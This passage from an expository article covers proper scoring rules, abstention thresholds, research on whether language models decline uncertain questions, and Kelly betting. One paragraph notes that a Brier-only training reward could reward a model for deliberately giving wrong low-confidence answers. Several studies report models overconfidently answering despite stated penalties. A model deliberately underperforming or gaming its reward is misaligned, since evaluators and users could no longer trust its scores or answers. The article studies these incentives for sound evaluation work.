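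The uncertainty term also makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different tests. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always reports 5% scores 0.0475, far better than A, despite having no skill. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases.

### Why calibration error is not a substitute

Expected calibration error (ECE) is roughly Murphy's reliability term with absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and it does not measure resolution. With the same two groups, A's ECE is 0.10 and B's is 0.33. The agent that always reports 0.60 has an ECE of zero, so it ranks above A on ECE even though A has a much better Brier score.

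In weather forecasting, a climatological forecast gives an event's historical frequency as its probability every day. Gneiting and Raftery note that this forecast is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too spread out to be of much use.

ECE doesn't reward a forecaster for distinguishing between items. On a very large test, a forecaster gets an ECE of zero whether it reports each item's true probability or the base rate for every item. On a small test, the base rate is usually the safer report. A forecaster who correctly assigns 70% to ten items will usually see more or fewer than seven successes, and ECE counts the gap as an error. Splitting the items into more groups creates more such gaps. An evaluator can still use ECE to diagnose a poor Brier score, but a developer who optimises ECE alone can reach a perfect value with confidences that carry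 no information about individual items.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

Many systems report no probability and simply answer or abstain. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A system with probability *p* of being right then expects from answering

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. Penalties for wrong answers are an old device in human exams. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating the threshold in the instructions to a language model, so that the model knows how much an error costs. (Their preprint gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2. It should be 3, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.)

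Ordinary accuracy is the case *t* = 0, in which errors carry no penalty, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

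The next table applies the rule to A and B at three thresholds. Each agent answers when its stated confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Loss for a wrong answer | A answers | A's points | B answers | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 8 | +4 | 10 | +2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | +1 | 10 | −6 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2 | +2 | 7 | −13 |

At a threshold of 0.50, B's overconfidence lowers its score only slightly, because an agent that is right 60% of the time gains points on average by answering everything. At higher thresholds, the same overconfidence lowers its score much more.

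In their experiments, Kalai and colleagues state the rule differently, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention. They consider this easier to understand, since 75% credit for abstaining makes it clear that a model should guess only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting *t* from these scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, −*t*/(1 − *t*) and 0, so this is the same rule on another scale. At *t* = 0.75, A gets 4 points for its right answers and 3.75 for its five abstentions, or 7.75 in total. B gets 6, and a system that always abstains gets 7.5. A therefore scores 0.25 more than the system that always abstains and B scores 1.5 less, which are the +1 and −6 in the table multiplied by 0.25.

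At any one threshold, the two versions rank systems identically. Averaging scores over several thresholds can produce different rankings, because the penalty version magnifies scores at high thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which tests whether open models follow such rules, reports both versions where the choice affects how the results are interpreted.

### Averaging over thresholds gives the Brier score

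Multiplied by 1 − *t*, the penalty rule becomes the one that Terven and his colleagues use, which gives the same profit or loss as a contract bought at price *t*. Now imagine a whole shelf of such contracts on the same answer, with prices spread evenly from 0 to 1. A system with confidence *c* buys every contract priced below *c*. Adding up the profits gives

if the answer is right: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − *t*) d*t* = *c* − *c*²/2

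if the answer is wrong: −∫₀ᶜ *t* d*t* = −*c*²/2

Doubling both amounts gives 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. Because 2*c* − *c*² equals 1 − (1 − *c*)², the score is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. For example, a system with a confidence of 0.80 scores 0.96 if right and −0.64 if wrong.

Twice the average profit per item on a test therefore equals accuracy minus the Brier score. A makes 0.219 per item, B makes 0.142, and an agent that always reports 0.60 makes 0.180. B still makes a profit because buying contracts on all ten answers is profitable at any price below 0.60, but it loses much of that gain on contracts priced above 0.60.

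Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this combined score as a training reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and credit it to Damani and colleagues. The point for a correct answer does not affect which confidence is best to report, but it matters when a system also controls its answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a wrong answer given with low confidence scores almost perfectly, so a system can be rewarded for failing on purpose.

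If an evaluator instead averages the penalty version evenly, the same integral gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*), which has no lower limit, for a wrong one. B's error on item 4 loses 2.54 points on this score, compared with 0.94 on the combined one, though a right answer at the same confidence earns nearly one point on both. Tan and colleagues put this reward at the underconfident end of a range they tested, because it penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount. In their experiments, the models' calibration tended to lean in the direction the reward favoured.

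The connection between thresholds and the Brier score also lets an evaluator score a system's confidence without asking the system to state it. The evaluator draws a random threshold *t* for each question, tells the system the threshold, and records only whether it answers. Awarding 2(1 − *t*) points for a right answer and deducting 2*t* for a wrong one gives, on average, the combined score for that confidence. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) proves that, for proper scores in general, yes-or-no comparisons with random thresholds are enough for an unbiased, though noisier, estimate. To separate accuracy from the Brier score, the evaluator also needs to know whether the withheld answers were right. The system also has to apply the threshold consistently, which many language models do not do.

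### Choosing which thresholds count

The thresholds do not have to be evenly spaced. In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted average of threshold losses. Conversely, any set of non-negative weights gives a proper score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier form of the result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

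At a threshold *t*, the loss is *t* for answering wrongly and 1 − *t* for declining an answer that would have been right. If each threshold is weighted by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), the total loss for a wrong answer at confidence *c* is the integral of 1/(1 − *t*) from 0 to *c*, which is −ln(1 − *c*). The total loss for a right answer is the integral of 1/*t* from *c* to 1, which is −ln *c*. These are the log score with its sign reversed. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the matching calculation for the Brier score and leaves the log score as an exercise. The log score penalizes false certainty so heavily because its weight at a threshold of 0.99 is about 25 times its weight at 0.50.

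Levinstein reads Schervish's theorem as an account of why accuracy is valuable. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain might use that belief to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive, or accept a bet. If they don't know which decision they will face, they can value the belief by averaging over all of them, and the theorem implies that this average is a proper score. The right score then depends on the decisions someone expects to face. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this to AI agents, with adjustable weights that change which mistakes are penalized most while keeping the score proper.

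Evaluators who care only about certain thresholds can restrict the average to those. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that the resulting score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. If all the thresholds lie between 0.70 and 0.95, reports of 0.20 and 0.60 get the same score because they lead to the same decision at every threshold. Capping confidence at 0.01 and 0.99 before taking logarithms also ignores the thresholds beyond the caps, which removes the infinite penalties.

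A Murphy curve plots the average loss at every threshold, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose weights. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that a forecaster whose curve is lower at every threshold is better on every proper score. A nearly meets this condition against B. It does better at every threshold between 0.30 and 0.97, but above 0.97 it abstains from everything, while B makes small profits on its first three answers, all of them right. An evaluator who cared only about decisions at 98% certainty would therefore prefer B, though based on only three items.

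A real market offers one price at a time, but profit and the Brier score remain connected. Suppose that a bettor with forecast *c* buys *c* − *q* contracts at price *q*, or sells if the number is negative. If the true chance is *p*, the expected profit is (*c* − *q*)(*p* − *q*), and a little algebra gives

2 × expected profit = (price's expected Brier score − forecast's expected Brier score) + (*c* − *q*)²

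A forecast that beats the price on the Brier score therefore makes money on average, before fees and the effect of the purchase on the price. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version, that every proper score has its own matching way of sizing bets. The last term also allows a bad forecaster to profit. In one of their examples, the price is 0.50, the true chance is 0.60 and the forecast is 0.90. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, but the bettor still gains on average because the forecast and the true chance are both above the price.

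### What a skipped forecast should earn

If a contest averages the Brier score over answered questions only, forecasters gain by skipping hard ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how strong this incentive is. An honest forecast at probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should therefore skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would make their average worse whatever the outcome. If A and B answered only their first three items, their averages would be 0.006 and 0.0002, and B would look like the better forecaster.

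One repair is to give each skipped question a fixed score. For a yes-or-no event, a report of 50% always scores 0.25. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which asks AI models to predict price charts, uses this approach to analyse markets whose direction is unpredictable by design. In those markets, abstaining is as good as reporting 50% if both get the same score, and 50% is the only best reply if abstaining scores worse. With the fixed score at 0.25, forecasters who know something about the outcome have no reason to skip, because they expect to score below 0.25 by answering. A lower, more generous fixed score brings back the problem. At 0.16, forecasters expect to do better by skipping every question where their probability is between 20% and 80%.

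Giving every skipped question a fixed score of 0.25 is harsh when everyone knows the answer is almost certainly no. A fairer reference is a forecast available to anybody, such as a base rate from past data or a market price, and a skipped question can get whatever score that forecast gets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov score agents by how far they improve on the market's Brier score, so an agent that copies the market price scores zero. If skipping also scores zero, it is as good as copying. An honest forecaster who knows the true chance *p* improves on a reference forecast *r* by (*p* − *r*)² on average, and gives up that gain by skipping.

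With a reference of 0.60, A's score over all ten items would worsen from 0.162 to 0.194 if it skipped all but its first three, because it would be withholding good forecasts. B's would improve from 0.317 to 0.192, because the base rate is better than the forecasts it would withhold.

This works only if the evaluator adds up the improvements or divides them by the total number of questions, including skipped ones. If the evaluator divides by the number answered, a small improvement can lower a forecaster's average. For example, when the crowd gives an event 5%, a forecaster who is certain it will not happen, and is right, improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. That would lower the average of someone who usually improves on it by 0.05. The reference also has to be a single forecast, not the average score of the other participants. Suppose that two people forecast 40% and 80%. Their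 mean forecast, 60%, beats the average of their two Brier scores by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, so a newcomer could gain 0.04 just by copying the mean. Sempere and Lawsen prove this in general. Dividing by the reference's score to get a percentage improvement is also a problem. Gneiting and Raftery note that such skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

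When the probability concerns a system's own answer, abstaining scores zero on the combined score from the shelf of contracts, because a system that abstains buys no contracts. If the system answers and honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which is never below zero. This suits settings where a doubtful answer does no harm as long as it is given with low confidence. If abstaining instead earns a credit *a*, answering has the higher expected score only when *p* is above √*a*. An evaluator who wants a threshold of 0.75 must therefore set the credit at 0.5625, since a credit of 0.75 would raise the threshold to 0.87.

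In the simpler rule, which gives 1 for a success, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a failure, *t* can represent the success rate of a person who takes over the tasks the system declines. If that person gets 75% of them right, *t* is 0.75, and the total score is the number of tasks the system and the person can expect to get right between them. With A, that is 7.75 out of ten. The person alone would get 7.5, and B, which declines nothing, gets 6.

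## Do language models decline when they should?

Stating a penalty for errors gives a system a reason to decline questions when its answer is doubtful. Whether language models do so has to be tested. A model may fail to identify its doubtful answers, identify them but give them anyway, or decline so often that it withholds good answers too.

### The case for stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Under conditions that usually hold after pretraining, a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting given statements into true and false. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to sort. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

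A model can avoid giving those errors to users by abstaining when it is uncertain, which is why Kalai and colleagues, in OpenAI's summary of their work, reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. Later training could teach models to abstain, but the researchers argue that the benchmarks developers compete on encourage guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined count only right answers and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for it, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a false claim.

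On this view, another specialised hallucination test would change little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. The team therefore wants established tests, including the software benchmark SWE-bench, to adopt the stated threshold *t*. One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting to it, whereas when the penalty is hidden, a bold model does best under some penalties and a cautious model under others.

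In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and his co-authors tried this with four frontier models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. All four abstained more as *t* rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where an error loses 3 and 9 points respectively, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The table gives their scores in points per question, as reported in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

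| Model | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was told to answer only when at least 90% sure. It lost an average of 1.01 points per question, and each error lost it nine points, so it answered at least 11% of all the questions wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro the figure is at least 17%.

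These models date from 2025, and newer ones know more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 67% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and about 24% incorrectly, which gives a clearly positive score at that test's penalty of one point per error. At three points per error, the same answers would have lost about four points per hundred questions, slightly worse than answering none. Fable 5.1 might well have abstained more if the test had announced the higher penalty, so the calculation shows only that its ordinary level of caution would not suit a user who penalizes errors more heavily.

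### Abstaining more is not the same as following the threshold

When a model abstains more under a stated rule, it may be applying the threshold, or it may only be responding to the reminder that abstaining is allowed. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, independent researcher Dongsun Moon tried to distinguish these explanations. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three successive training stages in four model families. The prompts instructed the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below *t*, and offered *t* points for abstaining. Some prompts also included a line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate over 500 factual questions.

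| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make any model more cautious. Other wording changes also had larger effects than the threshold. Two paraphrases of the 0.75 rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Adding a request for a short reply produced 9%, and permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%.

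Nobody can directly observe the probability that a model attaches to its answer, so Moon tested two requirements that any model following the rule must meet, whatever its probabilities are, provided that they don't change with *t*. First, coverage must not rise as *t* rises, but it did rise without the "I abstain" line. Second, the model must not decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Across five thresholds, decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions broke this second requirement, and for one model the share was 40.1%. Moon doesn't treat these shares as failure rates, because random variation could cause some of the reversals and the stated threshold might itself change a model's beliefs.

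In the remaining test, the models did not have to estimate anything. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, a compliant model gives the answer when the threshold *t* is 0.5 and withholds it when *t* is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. The scale is strict, and a model that switched at the right points but did so gradually might score only about 0.22, but the average was far below even that. It rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the same choice in the abstract, without a real question or answer.

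Passing the checks on coverage and reversals doesn't prove much by itself. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the models made few inconsistent decisions, largely because they declined nearly everything. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right. A model that believed each of those answers was more likely wrong than right would also have declined them all. If OLMo 3 believed this, its decisions could comply with the rule, and its fault would be failing to identify the answers that deserved more confidence.

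### Penalties, rewards and permission

Penalties seem to be a weak way to make a model cautious. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, and the ten models they tested barely changed how often they abstained. Explicitly instructing the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The models' reported confidence also stayed flat as the penalty rose, so increased confidence does not explain why they kept answering.

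In the same data, the models failed in different ways. On the very hard exam, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5-nano's decisions at these penalties matched that rule in only 19% of cases, so it mostly acted against its own stated confidence. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94% and matched the rule in 49% of cases. Many of its answers were consistent with its stated confidence, but that confidence was far too high.

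In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied each payoff separately. They tested GPT-5 mini on questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and things, and told it the payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under these payoffs, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 70%. After every abstention, the researchers required a best guess to see whether abstaining had prevented an error or withheld a correct answer.

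Under the original payoffs, GPT-5 mini withheld 48.1% of its wrong answers. When the researchers raised the penalty to 100 points, which raises the break-even probability to 99.4%, it withheld 47.4%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, it withheld 77.6% of its wrong answers, but also 32.3% of its right ones, up from 10.0%. The model clearly responded to the larger reward, but it still answered many questions when no answer could earn as much as abstaining, so it can't have been maximising its expected score.

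Moon's models hardly reacted to a higher *t*, although *t* was the reward for abstaining in that experiment too. Moon suggests that both results make sense if the presence of a reward for abstaining matters more than its size. GPT-5 mini's response to a reward of 40 suggests that size can matter when the change is extreme.

Simply inviting a model to say "I don't know" can have an even larger and less predictable effect. When Zong and colleagues tested this, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. Their I-CALM prompt combines announced payoffs, a request for a confidence estimate and a short list of principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. Without the confidence request, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25% and its abstentions became less selective, so stating its confidence apparently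 kept the model from declining indiscriminately.

A prompt can change how many questions a model answers without improving its choice of which ones to answer. When the number of answers was held equal, 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong under the I-CALM prompt, against 32.3% when only the answers with the highest stated confidence were kept. For Llama-3-8B, the prompt reduced the error rate from 57.1% under confidence-based selection to 51.5%, which still left more than half of the model's answers wrong.

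### Models do use their confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a model's decision to abstain does depend on its confidence, which the results above left in doubt. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the probability a model gave the option it chose. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant documents did.

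To test whether confidence causes abstention, the team altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence questions, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference while the model processed other questions pushed it towards high confidence, and subtracting it pushed it towards low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time at the strongest push towards high confidence.

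That effect is large, but its interpretation is less certain. The researchers classed a question as high-confidence when the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining. The difference they added may therefore contain a tendency to abstain as well as a representation of confidence. In their own statistical analysis, shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounts for 26%.

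A model can use its confidence to decide when to decline and still decide badly. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When allowed to decline, it declined 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. If it would otherwise have repeated its first-round answers, it would have got about 337 of the 566 declined questions right. Its option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, so a filter based on them should have done much better. The prompt may partly explain this, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

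Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which the team varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it abstained too readily. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Moon notes that it declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one that produced 100% abstention at the highest threshold. Gemma's results with that paraphrase therefore show that it can respond to a threshold under favourable wording, but they are weak evidence of how it responds to other wording.

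### How much does model size explain?

Across the experiments, the way a prompt offered abstention had a strong effect, and models did not apply a stated rule exactly. The results differ on whether the value of the threshold matters. GPT-4o and the four frontier models that Kalai and his co-authors tested all abstained more as the threshold rose. The four fully trained small models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* showed no detectable increase in abstention between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, even on questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA.

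Larger models may be better at following the instruction. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more when told the probability that its answer was right. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.15 on that test and Qwen3-14B scored 0.46. But this improvement with size did not appear when the models made decisions about their own answers. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and by less than one point for two models with 32 billion parameters.

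Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, two of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, also barely reacted. The form of the rule might account for some of the difference. Kalai's and Kumaran's teams stated the threshold as a probability, which a model can compare directly with its confidence, whereas Wang's team stated a penalty, which the model first had to convert into a threshold. This is a guess, and an experiment by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues that Moon describes is evidence against it, because frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew. Testing small and large models with both kinds of rule on the same questions would separate the effect of size from the effect of the rule's form.

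Size also affects the scores because larger models usually know more. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 of Moon's small models scored worse than a system that always abstains, while OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question better. When the small models had to answer everything, they were right on 35% to 61% of questions. A negative score at a high threshold therefore doesn't show whether a model decided badly or had few correct answers to give.

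### Applying the threshold from outside

If a model doesn't apply the threshold reliably, its operator can enforce it by passing every answer through an external confidence filter set at *t*. If the confidence estimates are fixed, raising the threshold can't increase coverage.

Applying the correct threshold to a model's stated confidence can prevent large losses without producing much value. When Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-5-nano, its average score at high penalties rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, which is still slightly worse than the score from always abstaining.

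Moon's filter used a different signal. It asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability the model gave to "true". The raw probabilities were badly calibrated, so Moon adjusted them using a sample of graded answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. When the models decided for themselves, using the "I abstain" line, they released only 7%, and 82% of those were right. Compared with always abstaining, the filter gained 0.092 points per question and the models' own decisions gained 0.025. A perfect selector would have gained 0.237. At 0.75 the filter had no clear advantage, and at 0.9 neither method differed from always abstaining by more than 0.01 points.

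The filter's success also depended on the source and number of the graded answers. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to the more obscure PopQA, the filter at 0.75 released too many answers and scored worse than always abstaining. When the probabilities were adjusted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious, a mistake that loses fewer points, and it still beat the models' own decisions at 0.5. For the released version of OLMo 3, a filter adjusted on 100 graded answers lost points at 0.75, while one adjusted on 200 made a small gain.

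Terven and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their trained selector, which had released more of Qwen3-14B's trivia answers with fewer errors. When they applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than the original model's confidence did (AUROC 0.79 against 0.65), but it still lost 0.012 points per question at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Strict grading explains part of the loss. In a hand-checked sample across both datasets, a reviewer accepted 40 of 62 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, usually because the answer key lacked a valid variant. After the team corrected the grades of the reviewed answers, the loss shrank to 0.004 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

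### Can training teach a model to follow the threshold?

Terven's team also tried training the answering model itself with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. None of the changes they tested produced a consistent gain over three repetitions. On TriviaQA, the best of four training recipes averaged 0.009 points per question, compared with 0.024 for a simple filter on the original model and 0.042 for the trained selector. The 12 reinforcement-learning runs took almost 24 hours of computing, and the three selector runs took less than two.

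Part of the difficulty comes from how the reward is calculated. The team's score deducts the threshold *t* from every answer, right or wrong, and training compares eight attempts at the same question. If all eight are answers, the threshold lowers every score equally and doesn't affect the comparison. It affects what the model learns only when some attempts abstain and others don't. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 points for the model trained with the matching penalty and by 2.2 points for a control model trained with the same penalty at every threshold.

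Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of correct decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when asked to reply in a few words. After training with four thresholds instead of two, the model correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but asking for a short reply still stopped it from abstaining. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B went better and beat always abstaining at a threshold not used in training. These experiments used small models and little computing, so they don't rule out that a large developer could train the behaviour. The results are also compatible with the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who mainly hoped that a stated penalty would change what developers optimise.

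### From questions to jobs

An agent deciding whether to accept a job has to estimate its chance of success before doing any of the work. For short questions, these advance estimates seem to be only slightly less accurate than judgements of finished answers. Moon asked the 12 models, before they answered, whether they knew the answer, and separately asked them whether a finished answer was correct. The average AUROC was 0.73 for the advance judgement and 0.75 for the later one.

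A long job is harder to judge because small errors in confidence accumulate. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent has a 97% chance of completing each one, and any failure is final. The agent will finish the job 54% of the time. If it overestimates its chance at each step by just two percentage points, it will expect to finish 82% of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, which makes the effect less severe, but they can also misjudge their ability to do so.

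Barkan and his co-workers tested both the predictions and the decisions. Every model they tried was overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except within the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several frontier models became more overconfident as they went along. Asking an agent for a new prediction halfway through a task is therefore not a dependable way to stop a failing attempt.

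Their one-dollar programming contracts also show what such judgement is worth. If an agent with an even chance of success accepts a share *h* of the contracts it would complete and a share *f* of those it would fail, its average profit per contract offered is

½*h* − ½*f* = ½(*h* − *f*)

Zong and colleagues use the difference *h* − *f* to judge whether abstentions fall on the right questions. An agent that accepts every contract earns nothing, but if it becomes more selective and accepts 80% of the contracts it would complete and 50% of those it would fail, it earns 15 cents per contract. Its ranking of the contracts may not have changed, as was the case for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

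Barkan's team found that decisions roughly matched stated confidence, which seems to contradict the studies of questions and penalties. The stakes probably explain much of the difference. At a threshold of 0.5, an overconfident agent that accepts nearly everything is acting consistently with its beliefs. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly agreed with stated confidence when penalties were low, but that the agreement collapsed at penalties of 10 or more. Contracts with a ten-dollar penalty for failure would be a harder test of whether an agent can turn down unprofitable work.

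## What does Kelly growth measure, and how does it relate to the log score?

In the quiz and contract experiments, each error carried the same penalty in points or dollars, regardless of earlier results. But when a bettor draws every stake from one bankroll, each loss leaves less money for later bets. In 1956, John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, found a rule that determines whether to bet and how much to stake. When a bettor follows it at fair odds, the growth of the bankroll equals the bettor's log score minus the market's.

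### The Kelly fraction

Each bet multiplies the bankroll by some factor, so the bankroll's growth over a series of bets is the product of those factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average logarithm per bet approaches a fixed value as the number of bets grows. Kelly used the logarithm for this reason, as Lynn notes in *The Kelly Criterion*, and not to represent how much the gambler values money.

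Suppose a contract has price *q* and pays out with probability *p*, and a bettor stakes a share *f* of the bankroll on it. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The expected log growth is therefore

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

At the maximum, the derivative is zero:

*p*(1 − *q*)/(*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)

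Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *f* leaves the Kelly fraction:

*f** = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

The numerator is the edge. If *p* is no higher than the price, there is no edge and the best stake is zero. If *p* is higher, the stake rises with the edge and reaches the whole bankroll only when *p* is 1. So the price is the threshold for acting, as it was for a system that could only answer or abstain. If *p* is below *q* and the market also sells the opposite outcome at 1 − *q*, then by the same reasoning the best stake on that outcome is (*q* − *p*)/*q*.

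Two bets with the same expected profit can have different Kelly stakes. Lynn compares an even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time with a five-to-one bet on a die that shows a six 20% of the time. Both earn an average of 20 cents per dollar staked, but the Kelly fraction is 20% for the coin bet and only 4% for the die bet, which loses 80% of the time.

### Staking too much

The next table shows what different stakes on the 60% coin do to a bankroll of $25 over 300 flips.

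| Share staked | Expected log growth per flip | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.0150 | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% (Kelly) | +0.0201 | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 30% | +0.0147 | $2,087 | $977 million |
| 40% | −0.0024 | $12 | $266 billion |
| 100% | −∞ | $0 | $14 trillion trillion |

Mean wealth keeps rising with the stake, but beyond 20% the increase comes from a few extremely lucky runs. Three wins and two losses, the typical result of five flips, turn a dollar into $1.11 at a 20% stake and into 99 cents at 40%. A bettor who stakes 40% is overbetting, as gamblers call it, and will most likely end up poorer despite having an edge and knowing the right side to back.

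Staking too much is a more serious mistake than staking too little. Staking half the Kelly fraction keeps three quarters of the growth, while staking double loses all of it. A bettor who is unsure of *p* therefore has reason to stake less than the formula gives. Many do so by staking a fixed share of the Kelly fraction, such as half, which is called fractional Kelly.

In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) calculate how misjudging a probability reduces growth. Near even odds, if the true edge is δ and the bettor's estimate is off by ξ, Kelly staking produces growth of about 2(δ² − ξ²), as long as the bettor still sees an edge and bets. A bettor who estimates the edge at twice its true size therefore gets about zero growth. For example, someone who thinks the 60% coin lands heads 70% of the time will stake 40%, and the table shows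 the result.

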